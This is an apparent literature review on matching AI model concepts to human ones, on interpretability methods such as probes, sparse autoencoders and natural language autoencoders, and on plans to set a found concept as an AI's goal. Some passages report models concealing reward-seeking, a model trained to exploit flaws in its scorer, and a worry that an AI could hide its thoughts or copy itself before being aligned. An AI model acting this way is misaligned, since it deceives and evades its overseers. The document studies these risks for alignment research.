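Agreement between models would be of little use if none of them agreed with people. The largest set of human comparisons comes from the THINGS project, which covers 1,854 objects. Participants see three objects and choose the one least like the other two. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) explains that the third object provides context for comparing the other two. Tomato and milk go together if the third object is a table, because both are food. If the third object is wine, milk may go with wine instead, because both are drinks.

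By 2025, the data contained 4.7 million judgements from 12,340 people, according to *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025). To get a model's answer, researchers find the two objects with the most similar representations and count the third as the odd one out. Guessing would be right a third of the time, and no model can be right every time because people often disagree. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022), which tested vision networks, puts the highest achievable accuracy at about 67%.

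*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) tested representations from the language model LLaMA3-70B. They predicted human choices but remained below the study's estimated ceiling of 67.67%. The model was at some disadvantage because it had learned from words, while the participants had judged pictures.

Language models can also answer such questions directly. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) used 3,600 human judgements about 30 items to place the items in a three-dimensional space. The space predicted new judgements with 75% accuracy, which matched the level of agreement between participants. People's answers in different tasks reflected one underlying structure, but the models' answers did not. Language models have improved greatly since then, so this finding may not apply to current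 ones. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) used 35,000 judgements from each of 77 models to look for the features that make a model's representations more human-like.

Even reaching the ceiling would show only that a model groups familiar objects as people typically do. The THINGS objects are concrete and easy to name, so the data contain nothing about friendship or loyalty. The task also doesn't require judging whether something *is* a tree.

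### Categories and their typical members

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, came closer to testing boundaries by comparing models with human categories such as "bird" and "furniture". They digitised three classic psychology studies with 1,049 items in 34 categories, and took vectors for the items from more than 40 language models. They then grouped each model's vectors into clusters with a standard algorithm, using the human categories only to set the number of clusters.

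Shani and colleagues scored how well the models' groupings matched human categories using adjusted mutual information, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical groupings. The models' best layers averaged about 0.55. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, as high as some models a hundred times its size. Older word vectors, learned from little more than which words occur near each other, did about as well as many of the large models. Much of the overlap with human categories therefore seems to come from simple patterns in text, and larger models don't reliably show more overlap.

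These scores show a lot of disagreement, but some of it may be due to the clustering algorithm, which sorts items into compact groups. A model could represent the difference between fruit and vegetables along one direction while the algorithm groups the items by something else. A probe trained on labelled examples might find a boundary that clustering misses.

The models did worse on typicality. People consider a robin a better example of a bird than a bat, and an orange a better example of a fruit than a squash. For most models, the correlation with these human ratings was below 0.2. But these correlations came from the model's input vectors, before it has processed the word in context, so they may underestimate how well the model captures typicality. One of the three human studies also found that category membership is a matter of degree. A plaster might count as clothing to some extent,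 so there may be no exact human boundary for a model to match.

To explain the difference, Shani and colleagues propose that models and people make different trade-offs between compression and detail. For items X grouped into categories C, they calculate

L = I(X; C) + β · (average squared distance from each item to the centre of its category).

The first term is the number of bits of information that an item's category gives about its identity. Sorting 1,049 items into 34 equal categories gives about 5 of the 10 bits needed to identify an item. The second term measures how much detail is lost by treating everything in a category alike, and β sets its weight. Lower L is better, and the models' clusters scored lower than the human categories. Shani and colleagues infer that models compress aggressively, while people keep "inefficient" categories that preserve more meaning.

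The comparison probably favours the models. People's concepts don't come as vectors, so the distances have to be measured in a model's own space. The clustering algorithm chooses groups to make those distances small, which gives its clusters an advantage over human categories. The result still shows that people's categories aren't simply the tightest clusters in a model's representation, so designers can't expect to find "furniture" by taking the nearest cluster.

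### Words for trees, plants and animals

Comparing human societies also provides evidence about which concepts learners share. In the 1960s, the anthropologist Brent Berlin, working with Breedlove and Raven, studied how speakers of Tzeltal, a Mayan language of southern Mexico, classify plants. Tzeltal has no single word for "plant", but its words for tree, grass, vine and herb cover some 80% of its plant categories.

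Berlin later proposed that this pattern is general. According to *Ethnobiological classification*, a set of lecture notes from Michigan State University, he held that classes as broad as "plant" and "animal" usually have no name, while classes such as "tree" usually do. According to further notes from the university, languages probably have no more than ten or fifteen classes at the level of "tree".

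The claim that most languages of small-scale societies name "tree" but not "plant" or "animal" broadly agrees with Berlin's work, but it has exceptions. Berlin's rules are also less certain than they may sound. In *The question of universals in ethnobiological nomenclature*, Si points out that few of the proposed universals have been rigorously tested on a large sample of languages, and that languages in mainland Southeast Asia violate some of them. Si's own study of 22 such languages covers names for narrower kinds, such as "oak", so it doesn't directly test the claim about "plant".

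People can have a concept without having a word for it. Berlin and colleagues established that Tzeltal speakers distinguish plants from animals, even though neither class has a name. Likewise, a model might have a useful concept that no human word describes, and designers who searched only for concepts with familiar names would miss it.

*Ethnobiological Classification* (Berlin, 1992) attributes the similarities in how cultures classify plants and animals to people's largely unconscious sense of their natural groupings. This explanation depends on both the world and the human mind, so it leaves open how many of these groupings an AI would share. Trees, for example, don't form a single branch of evolution. An apple tree is more closely related to a strawberry plant than to a pine, so a learner mainly interested in genetics would have good reason to group it with the strawberry. People everywhere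 may group it with the pine because they can see its shape and have similar uses for wood, shade and fruit.

Translating the Tzeltal word *te'* as "tree" doesn't show that the two words cover exactly the same plants. About a fifth of Tzeltal plant categories fall outside the language's four main plant classes. Two speakers could agree about every oak and pine and still disagree about whether a bamboo or a banana plant is a tree.

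## How are concepts found inside a model, and how reliable are the methods?

Even if a model has a concept close to human flourishing, designers have to find it among everything else its activations represent. Byrnes describes how they could pick the wrong concept. Someone plays the model a video of a speaker saying "human flourishing" and records which activations respond. Those activations might represent people living well, the phrase itself, or a video of someone saying it. Because the video involves all three, this test can't show which one the activations represent.

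Other inputs can separate them. Each column below shows how the pattern should respond if it has that meaning.

| Input | People living well | The phrase | A video of someone saying it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original video | Active | Active | Active |
| A story about a happy, healthy town that never uses the phrase | Active | Silent | Silent |
| A written spelling test that includes the phrase | Silent | Active | Silent |
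| A video of a language teacher pronouncing the phrase | Silent | Active | Active |

These inputs test what the activations respond to. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this kind of evidence from stronger evidence about how the model uses the activations. If a classifier can predict a concept from the activations in many contexts, they contain information about it. If changing the activations also changes the model's behaviour in the expected way, the model is using something tied to the concept.

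### Probes

To train a probe, a researcher collects passages with and without the concept, runs the model on them, and fits weights w and a constant b to the activations h so that

P(concept | h) = σ(w·h + b),

where σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The model itself doesn't change.

The weights also give a concept direction. Been Kim and colleagues, who called it a concept activation vector in 2018, used it to ask whether a concept affects a classifier's decisions. For example, they could take a direction v for "striped" and calculate how much the classifier's score f for "zebra" would rise if the activations moved slightly along it:

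S = ∇f(h)·v.

The result for the whole class is the share of zebra pictures with a positive S. The researchers repeated the calculation with different random comparison pictures, because a direction found by chance would not give consistent results.

Researchers usually judge a probe by its accuracy on new passages. Prasad and colleagues use probes to detect false claims in a model's answers and later as rewards. They also read through the probes' predictions on sample text and tested whether the scores were calibrated. If they are, about 80% of the claims scored at 0.8 should be false. The labels came from another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which searched the web to check each claim, so the probes are calibrated to Gemini's labels, including any systematic errors.

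A powerful probe can also score well by learning the task itself rather than by reading a concept from the model. Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to detect this. The researcher gives each word a random label and trains a second probe to predict the labels. No model has a concept that matches them, so a probe that succeeds must be memorising. A good probe does much better on the real task than on the random one. Michael, Botha and Tenney took a related precaution in *Asking without Telling* (2020) by choosing the smallest probe that reached at least 97% of the best performance.

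Even small probes have a problem, because they ordinarily test only for categories that the researcher has already chosen. In their main experiment, Michael and colleagues trained a probe only on whether a phrase named something, not on whether that was a person, a place or a date. The probe could sort the names into up to 32 groups of its own. It put people in a separate group when applied to the language model ELMo, but grouped them with countries and nationalities when applied to BERT. For BERT, the groups from a probe trained on the full labels matched the human categories with a score of 0.87 out of 1, while the best version without those labels scored 0.48. Putting everything in one group would have scored 0.23.

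The supervised probe could find "person" in BERT even though it was not a prominent category in BERT's activations. A probe for human flourishing could similarly combine separate signals for health, wealth and friendship. It would classify most passages correctly, and designers might wrongly conclude that the model had a single concept they could use.

Probes can also fail on kinds of data they weren't trained on. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann tested probes trained to classify statements as true or false. The probes did badly on statements containing "not", a failure that an ordinary test on statements like those in the training set would have missed. This failure suggests the probes had learned something that only correlated with truth in the training set.

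### Differences of mean activations

The simplest way to find a direction requires no training. The researcher averages the activations for passages with the concept, and subtracts the average for passages without it:

v = mean(h⁺) − mean(h⁻).

The score for a new passage is h·v. To steer the model, the researcher adds αv to its activations, where α sets the strength.

The difference-of-means direction can differ from a probe's even when both are computed from the same passages. Suppose a model stores two numbers. The first is f + a, where f measures how much a passage is about flourishing and a measures how academic its language is. The second is a on its own. A probe can recover f exactly with weights of (1, −1), because subtracting the second number removes the effect of academic language. If the two sets of passages are equally academic, the difference of means points along (1, 0).

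Adding (1, 0) to the activations raises f by one and doesn't change a. Adding the probe's direction raises f by two but also lowers a by one, so the model would write about flourishing in less academic language. The probe's second weight, which cancels out a distraction, causes this side effect when someone uses the probe for steering.

The difference of means can pick up other differences between the two sets of passages. If the passages about flourishing come from philosophy journals and the others from newspapers, the first set might be higher by one in both f and a. The difference is then (2, 1), and steering along it also makes the text more academic. The probe could still use (1, −1). Neither method could separate the phrase from the subject if every passage about flourishing contained the phrase and no other passage did.

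### Sparse autoencoders

In a sparse autoencoder, as Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, describe it, an encoder turns the activations h into a long list of feature strengths z, and a decoder turns z back into an approximation ĥ:

z = σ(hW_enc + b_enc)

ĥ = zW_dec + b_dec.

Here σ sets weak responses to zero. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₀,

where ‖z‖₀ is the number of active features and λ is the penalty for each one. Every row of W_dec is a candidate concept direction, which a person or a language model then labels.

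The penalty favours descriptions with few active features, and these features need not match human concepts. Suppose the activations for a passage about flourishing contain a direction u, and those for a passage about children flourishing at school contain u + s. A dictionary with separate features for u and s needs two active features to describe the second passage, while a dictionary with features for u and u + s needs only one and reconstructs both passages just as well. Training therefore favours the second dictionary, in which the general flourishing feature doesn't activate on passages about flourishing at school. Researchers call this feature absorption. A designer who looked only at passages that activate the general feature would miss the problem, because it occurs in passages that should activate the feature but don't.

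Features can also split as the dictionary gets larger. A small dictionary might have one feature for flourishing, while a larger one has separate features for ancient philosophy, public health and child development. Neither size is the correct one, so a designer has to decide which features to combine, and that again requires a definition of flourishing.

The random numbers at the start of training affect the features too. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in these numbers. Autoencoders with about 131,000 features, trained on one part of the language model Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a set of features is a useful way to divide up the activations but not a list of what the model "truly" uses.

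Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. For each feature, they estimated the probability that a similar one would appear in an independently trained autoencoder. The stable features, those likely to reappear, carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and predict text. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare details of spelling or wording.

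Many unstable features also belonged to a larger structure that did reappear. For example, a concept might occupy a plane in activation space instead of a single direction. One autoencoder might describe the plane with a horizontal and a vertical axis, and another with two axes turned by 45 degrees. The closest features from the two autoencoders would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.71, even though both pairs describe the same plane. If flourishing occupies a plane in this way, designers can reliably find the plane, but the direction they get within it depends on chance.

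According to *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), an autoencoder that works well may still have features that other training runs don't reproduce.

### The AxBench comparison

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods on 500 concepts, using two versions of Google's language model Gemma 2. For each concept, the methods that needed labels got 144 passages, and the researchers tested detection on about 72 others. Some test passages used related words in a different sense. For instance, a passage about the card game bridge would be a hard case for a concept about bridges over rivers.

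The detection score is the probability that a random passage with the concept scores higher than one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. For steering, a language model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean, which is low if any rating is low.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
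| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Asking a language model in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen with labelled passages | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |
| Autoencoder feature chosen by its existing label | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The sparse autoencoders did poorly even though the list of concepts came from their own feature labels. Wu and colleagues partly blamed the labels. A language model had written them, and they often described particular words and missed broader ideas. Using labelled passages to choose features raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but didn't improve steering.

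The linear probe was nearly the best method for detecting concepts but one of the worst for steering, so detection results alone are not a reliable guide to how well a method steers. The academic-language example shows one way this can happen, although Wu and colleagues did not establish the cause.

A classifier given only a list of the words in each passage scored 0.914, close to the best method. A method could therefore pass most of the test by recognising a concept's usual vocabulary. This matters even more for Byrnes's example, "human flourishing". If a method scored 0.94 for that concept on a similar test, designers would have little reason to think they had found a representation of people living well rather than of the language people use to discuss it.

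Google DeepMind's interpretability team also reported disappointing results in March 2025. It had tested whether sparse autoencoders could help detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request absent from the training data. Ordinary linear probes did better, and the team gave work on sparse autoencoders lower priority.

Jørgensen and Hansen think AxBench was unfair to the autoencoders. They matched features to topics using posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag questions with labels such as "baseball". For each forum, they kept the 50 best matches after removing rare tags and features that seemed unlikely to affect the model's output. On several forums, steering with these features worked about as well as LoRA, a light form of retraining that had scored about 0.6 on the larger Gemma model in AxBench, though prompting still worked better.

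This is a real improvement, and it suggests that bad labels caused much of the earlier failure. In support of this, the features steered nearly as well when Jørgensen and Hansen didn't estimate each feature's effect on output, so choosing features by what they respond to was mostly enough. But their procedure keeps whichever features and topics match best, while in AxBench each method has to find a feature for a given concept. Designers who want human flourishing also start with a given concept, and can't replace it with another that has a cleaner feature.

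The ratings are also imperfect. Jørgensen and Hansen found that the language model judging the responses gave a concept score of zero to some that fully matched the requested topic. They describe steering with features as a kind of controlled damage to the model, which makes it more useful for checking a label than for running a product.

### Natural language autoencoders

All of these methods produce a direction that someone still has to interpret. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a tool from Anthropic that writes the interpretation itself. It consists of two modified copies of the language model under study. The verbaliser V receives an activation and writes a short description. The reconstructor R reads only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training minimises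 the average of

‖h − R(V(h))‖².

This formula doesn't require the description to be true or even readable. The two copies could develop a private code, and in some early runs the text turned into gibberish while the reconstructions improved. The researchers therefore started by training both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. After this step, the descriptions accounted for 30–40% of the variation in the activations, and further training raised this to 60–80%. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in their ordinary meaning.

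To test whether the descriptions reflected something the model used, the researchers edited them. In the test, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse, along with related words, and passed both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two results to the model's activations. About half the time, the second line ended in "mouse" or "house".

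That edit might have worked just by making mouse-related words more likely. Another experiment is harder to explain this way. A user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered the model with the difference. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, even though the edit added no word for "odd". This is good evidence that the activation carried a belief about the reward. However, the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it on Anthropic's public service.

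Natural language autoencoders can also find things nobody thought to look for. In one test, AI agents investigated a model that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit known flaws in the system that scored it. With them, the agents could identify this motive without access to the training data. Sparse autoencoders revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but did not reliably help the agents find the motive behind them. The layer mattered, because verbalisers trained on a later layer mentioned the habits but not the motive.

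The main weakness is that the descriptions contain many false claims, and more training did not reduce them. For a passage about Korean history, one description named a historical work that the passage did not mention. Claims about general themes were right more often than claims about details. A claim was also more likely to be true if it appeared in the descriptions for neighbouring words. Removing true claims made the reconstruction worse than removing false ones did, but the difference was too noisy to use for judging whether a particular claim was true.

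For Byrnes's video, the tool might well produce the description "speech about human flourishing", which would get the theme right but fit all three meanings. The tool is least reliable on details, such as whether the activation represents people living well or someone talking about it. Designers could edit the description towards one meaning and see how the model's behaviour changed, which would at least give them a direction to test on the inputs in the first table.

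Another problem with the tool is that the verbaliser is a whole language model, so it might infer information that the activation doesn't contain. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that a linear probe has much less capacity to add such information.

### The non-linear representation dilemma

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that this problem can be serious even for methods that test cause and effect. The paper studies causal abstraction, in which researchers claim that a network carries out a particular algorithm and check the claim by changing the network's activations.

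One of their tasks gives the network two pairs of objects. It should answer "yes" if both pairs match or both differ, and "no" otherwise. A natural algorithm first works out whether the left pair matches, then whether the right pair matches, and compares the results. To check whether the network does this, a researcher has to find the part of its activations that stores "the left pair matches". The procedure has four steps:

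1. Run the network on a first input, such as oak–oak and elm–elm, for which the answer is "yes".
2. Run it on a second input whose left pair differs, such as oak–elm.
3. Copy the part that supposedly stores the left result from the second run into the first.
4. Check whether the answer changes to "no", as the algorithm predicts.

The score is the share of such swaps that give the predicted answer.

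The stored result may be spread over many neurons, so researchers apply a reversible map to the activations, swap some of the new coordinates, and map back. Most use a linear map, usually a rotation. Sutter and colleagues asked what happens if any reversible map is allowed.

They proved that a perfect map then exists for essentially any algorithm that gives the right answers. The theorem assumes that the network also solves the task, that it is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps, and that the possible inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each layer must also keep different inputs distinct and be able to produce every possible answer.

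The reason is easiest to see if the map is an enormous lookup table. Different inputs give different activations, so the table can match the activations to their input and list the values the algorithm would calculate for it. When someone swaps one of those values, the table can supply activations that lead to the answer the algorithm predicts. The swap works every time because the algorithm's results are already stored in the table.

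Such maps can also be learned in practice. With flexible maps, Sutter and colleagues got more than 80% of swaps right in small networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. They then tested language models on sentence completion. In one example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, so the model should continue with "Juana". Flexible maps reached 100% accuracy on models with random weights. Flexible maps also fitted the proposed algorithm to small models that never learned the task, though the fit was worse after training than before.

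A linear map may miss concepts that a network stores in a more complicated way, while an unrestricted map can find almost anything. A flexible enough map could find "human flourishing" in a random network as long as the activations preserved the text, because the map itself could contain the concept. Designers who extracted it would have built a separate classifier and learned nothing about the model's values or beliefs. Very powerful probes have the same problem, which can produce the human simulator from the vault problem.

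### The case for simple mappings

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) accepts the theorem but denies that it makes causal abstraction useless. The paper argues that even a very complicated map gives researchers a way to control the network, at least in principle, so it is reasonable to say that the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense. But researchers usually want to know what a network will do with inputs they haven't tried, and a map that relies on a table of known inputs can't help them predict that.

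Geiger and colleagues consider a mapping a good explanation of a network if it matches how the network actually processes new inputs. An explanation of a child's behavior can be tested the same way. Suppose a child can judge whether two pairs of shapes or faces match in the same way, and we explain this by saying that the child compares the items in each pair and then compares the results. The child should then be able to do the same with arrows. If the child fails, the explanation was wrong or too broad.

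Sutter and colleagues' results support this reply. In the sentence task, the flexible map failed when the test names differed from the training names. Linear maps approached perfect scores only on the fully trained model, and their scores roughly followed the model's progress in learning the task. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive, but they say they can't turn the intuition into a formal argument for linear maps.

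One reason to expect linear maps to work for many concepts is that a neuron in the next layer starts by taking a weighted sum of the activations, so it can easily use information stored along a direction. Geiger and colleagues report that in a network trained on the matching-pairs task, researchers couldn't find the algorithm's variables in separate sets of neurons, but a rotation was enough to reveal them. They also cite work by Huang and colleagues in which variables found with linear maps helped predict whether a model would succeed on altered versions of a task, such as one with prices in Turkish lira instead of dollars.

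But a model may not store a concept linearly. Small recurrent networks can store the symbols of a sequence at different magnitudes, so that no linear map can separate them. Geiger and colleagues knew of no causal variable in a pretrained large language model that required a non-linear map, although some features need several dimensions. Sutter and colleagues consider the evidence for non-linear concepts strong. Searching only linear maps is therefore a sensible first step, but a failed search doesn't show that the concept is missing.

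Work from 2026 keeps some of these restrictions but does not remove the ambiguity. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines a representation using only linear maps that cannot lengthen a vector, but notes that more than one alignment can exist between the same two causal models. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning* (2026) points out that even if a network and an algorithm agree under every corresponding intervention, this may not show where each variable is in the network.

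We also can't use simplicity to choose between the meanings in Byrnes's example, because a model could have one linear direction for people living well and another for the phrase, and both could affect what it writes. Geiger and colleagues' account of representation is more useful here. In their account, an internal state represents something only if it carries information about that thing, the system uses that information, and the state can be wrong.

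The last condition suggests a test. Suppose a candidate direction for flourishing is active when the model processes a description of a film about cheerful factory workers. Designers could then add that the government staged the film and the workers were starving. If the direction represents people living well, its activity should fall, and so should its effect on what the model writes about the workers' lives. If the direction stays active, it probably represents how the film looks or what the narrator says. Designers could repeat this with many kinds of deception, but only kinds they can recognise and describe.

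## How could a concept, once found, be made the goal?

Once designers have found a direction in a model's activations that reliably represents human flourishing, they can measure how strongly it is present and can add it to the activations. Neither step makes the model pursue flourishing, which requires the concept to affect which plans the model chooses. Anyone proposing to turn a concept into a goal therefore has to assume something about how the system makes choices. Byrnes assumes a separate value function, Wentworth a general search process, and Herd, in the version he favours, an agent that takes its goal from a written sentence.

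### Giving a concept high value

Byrnes's 2023 plan is for AI that learns roughly as a brain does during a lifetime. In such a system, the world model would produce thoughts, including plans, and the value function would score them. In people, he places the world model roughly in the cortex and the value function roughly in the basal ganglia. Someone deciding what to do thinks of something, notices how appealing it is, and goes on to the next thought.

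He asks readers to imagine that the person they most admire announces that the moon is wonderful, and that they become moon enthusiasts as a result. In his account, this is an edit to the value function, and it makes every thought that involves the moon more appealing. He treats a thought as a combination of concepts and its value as something like a weighted average of theirs:

V(thought) = w₁v₁ + … + wₙvₙ.

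Here vᵢ is the value of a concept and wᵢ is its share of the thought. For example, the thought of a moon poster combines "the moon", "poster on a wall" and "white circle on a black background". If "the moon" has a value of 10 and makes up half of the thought, and the other concepts have a value of 0, the poster has a value of 5.

The plan for an AI applies the same edit deliberately:

1. Train the AI until it has learned what people mean by "human flourishing".
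2. Find the activations that correspond to this concept, and check them.
3. Give the concept a very high value and set the value of everything else to zero.
4. Let the AI continue. It should now favour plans that involve human flourishing.

A simple average would wrongly count a plan to blow up the moon as good, because the plan involves the moon. In a footnote, Byrnes suggests that such a thought has two steps, that the moon is there in the first step and gone in the second, and that the drop in value counts against the thought. In the example above, the value falls from 10 to 0, so the plan would score −10. Byrnes leaves out the details and says he is still somewhat unsure of them, but they determine whether the AI protects human flourishing or merely likes thinking about it. Even with this correction, his moon enthusiast starts to value moon-themed trading cards, and an AI might similarly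 come to value speeches about flourishing.

Byrnes doesn't expect the AI to trick itself into believing that people are flourishing, because it would have to plan the deception and would judge that plan by its current values, under which a false belief helps nobody. A commenter objected that people often protect a shallow version of what they care about, such as "peace and harmony" that amounts to avoiding conflict. Byrnes accepted that an AI could fail in a similar way.

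He also concedes several practical problems. The AI must understand human flourishing before anyone can assign value to it, but by then it may be able to hide its thoughts or make backup copies of itself. Byrnes hopes that the understanding will come first, and that designers can lengthen the time in between by isolating the AI or by starting with pure prediction. Herd is more confident that designers can stop training at the right time, because networks have so far learned at a fairly predictable rate.

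An AI that values nothing except flourishing might also be incompetent. It would see no point in recharging its battery unless it worked out, every time, that a charged battery would eventually help people. An all-knowing agent could do this, but a real one needs to store the conclusion by giving recharging some value of its own. Byrnes therefore suggests letting the old values fade gradually while the AI's normal learning process assigns new value to whatever turns out to be useful for flourishing.

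This creates another problem, because the useful steps become valuable in their own right. The AI might reflect on its life and decide that it cares more about well-kept to-do lists than about people. Byrnes is somewhat reassured that a step should gain less value than the goal it serves. But under his averaging rule, this may not be enough. Suppose flourishing is worth 10 and keeping a to-do list has come to be worth 8. A plan that is half about flourishing and half about neutral logistics would score 5, while a plan only about keeping lists would score 8.

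Byrnes calls his plan mediocre. He says he has no strong reason to believe either that it would work or that it wouldn't, and he is aiming only for a future much better than the present. He says the plan is probably irrelevant to AI built in a very different way, which may include today's language models.

### Retargeting the search

Wentworth assumes that training produces a general-purpose search process, which can take in a description of almost any problem and look for a solution. Designers would find both this process and the concept, then rewire the process so that the concept became its target. His plan doesn't require a part of the system that assigns value to thoughts.

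He sees this as a baseline for judging more elaborate schemes, many of which also assume excellent tools for reading a model's internals. Like Herd, he thinks setting the goal directly would remove the worry that training had produced a different one. Designers would still have to choose the right target, and he doesn't consider the method robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be fatal. He also expects designers would have to repeat the procedure during training, and build the target from the model's own concepts rather than find it already there.

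A commenter doubted that capable models would search in this way. A model couldn't consider every possible plan, because there might be 10^100 of them and it may be able to perform only 10^15 operations. It might consider ten plans, or a million, and pick the best, but then most of the selection happens when it decides which plans to consider. Suppose an AI trained to run a paper mill proposes a million ways of harvesting a forest. If designers retarget only the final choice towards healthy trees, the AI will choose the least damaging harvest and may never propose planting anything.

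The final choice still matters somewhat. If plan quality follows a bell curve, the best of ten random plans is on average about 1.5 standard deviations better than a typical one, and the best of a million is about 4.9 better. Retargeting the choice would therefore help if good plans were uncommon among those the AI proposed, but not if they were practically absent.

Wentworth replied that a search process can generate its own guidance for a new problem by first solving an easier version. In a maze, for example, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance to the exit, which is a useful guide to which paths to try first and works for any start and exit. He also pointed out that people often take on very different tasks. One man's job over a couple of years included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice, building a prototype office and shipping books abroad by Christmas.

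The two had partly been discussing different designs. The commenter had imagined a system that only searched for ways to achieve one fixed goal, so training would fill it with shortcuts specific to that goal. Wentworth had in mind a system that reuses the same search process for different subproblems. An AI that wants to plant a forest might use it to find land, then to buy seedlings. Designers would change the goal of only the top-level search and let the AI set the goals of the others. The commenter agreed that a trained model could work like this, but still expected most models to rely more heavily on habits suited to their training.

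Another commenter used the chess program Stockfish to illustrate how retargeting might make an AI less capable. Stockfish combines search with a great deal of specialised knowledge about which positions are likely to win. Giving it a different goal, such as keeping as many pawns as possible, would mean discarding much of that knowledge. A retargeted AI could similarly be much worse at promoting human welfare than it had been at its original task, and lose out to unmodified AIs. Others replied that a system so specialised wouldn't have the general abilities that make AI dangerous. This is a fair reply for extreme cases, but people have general abilities too, and Wentworth himself says that they act mostly on stored habits and seldom use their own search process.

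Researchers can study whether networks plan internally. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a planning mechanism inside a recurrent network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, so training can produce planning. But a mechanism that plans how to push boxes is still far from one that would accept "human flourishing" as its target.

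Wentworth's plan also needs complete success in interpreting the model's internals, because understanding only a third of a search process might not allow anyone to retarget it at all. The first commenter preferred methods such as debate, in which two AIs criticise each other's answers, partly because even a little access to the AIs' internals would make such methods work better.

### Goals stated in language

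Herd's own version, discussed in *Goals selected from learned knowledge* and its comments, is for agents built around a language model. Developers would add a memory for past events and some machinery that keeps the agent on task, then write its main goal in ordinary language. They wouldn't need to find a concept direction, because the words activate the concept. People would check the goal carefully and review the agent's written reasoning. But designers would have to trust that the agent understands the words as they do, and that its written reasoning matches what it is really doing. Herd thinks the reasoning usually matches, and would add checks for when it doesn't.

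A commenter compared giving an AI a goal to raising children. A child told not to hit his friends may obey only because he is attached to his mother. Herd replied that parents can only suggest a goal, because they can't set how much the child cares about it. But designers could edit the connections between an AI's concept of hitting people and the part of the AI that predicts reward, so that the thought of hitting people became strongly negative.

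That answer works for Byrnes's plan but not for Herd's favourite plan. A language model also may not act on a sentence in its prompt. Whether it does depends on how earlier training shaped its response to instructions, and much of that training used human feedback.

Herd conceded that training on human feedback may already pick out learned concepts when he replied to another commenter, who had cited a hypothesis that such training adds little new and mostly makes a model behave as it already would have in the right context. The commenter added that even when a system learns entirely from rewards, the habits it acquires depend on which concepts come naturally to it first. Herd went further and said that training on human feedback selects goals whether or not the hypothesis is true, though the goals are badly specified, for example "do things people like in these contexts". He wondered whether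 "explicit goal selection" would have been a better name for his approach.

It probably would, since the deliberate choice distinguishes his approach from ordinary training. But if the written goal's effect depends on training with human feedback, the explicit method has some of the same uncertainty as the implicit one.

### The maze agent

The first detailed attempt to redirect a trained agent by editing its internal representation of a goal used a simple maze game. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network that other researchers had trained to reach a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the 5 × 5 area at the top right of the maze. When Mini and colleagues put it elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top right corner. Three measurements of distance in the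 maze predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the agent would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would.

About halfway through, the network had 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations that roughly corresponded to a map of the maze. The researchers looked at these grids and found 11 channels that were active wherever the cheese was. They then replaced the activations in these channels with those from another maze and checked the agent's most likely move at the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner divide. The move changed in 40% of cases if the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% if it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly, but not entirely, through the position of the cheese.

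Mini and colleagues also set just one of the layer's 32,768 activations, in one of these channels, to a high value. The agent often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. The researchers measured how well this worked by taking the geometric mean of the probabilities of each step along the direct route to the chosen square. In mazes of 13 × 13 squares, the mean was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11.

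These numbers imply a low chance of following the direct route without a mistake, because the agent has to get every step right. For a route of ten steps, the chances are about 1.3% and 2.6%. An agent that takes a wrong turn may still reach the target square, so these percentages underestimate how often it arrives. The edits worked best for squares near the usual path to the top right corner. Moving the real cheese worked better than any edit, which suggests that the network also tracks the cheese in ways the researchers hadn't found.

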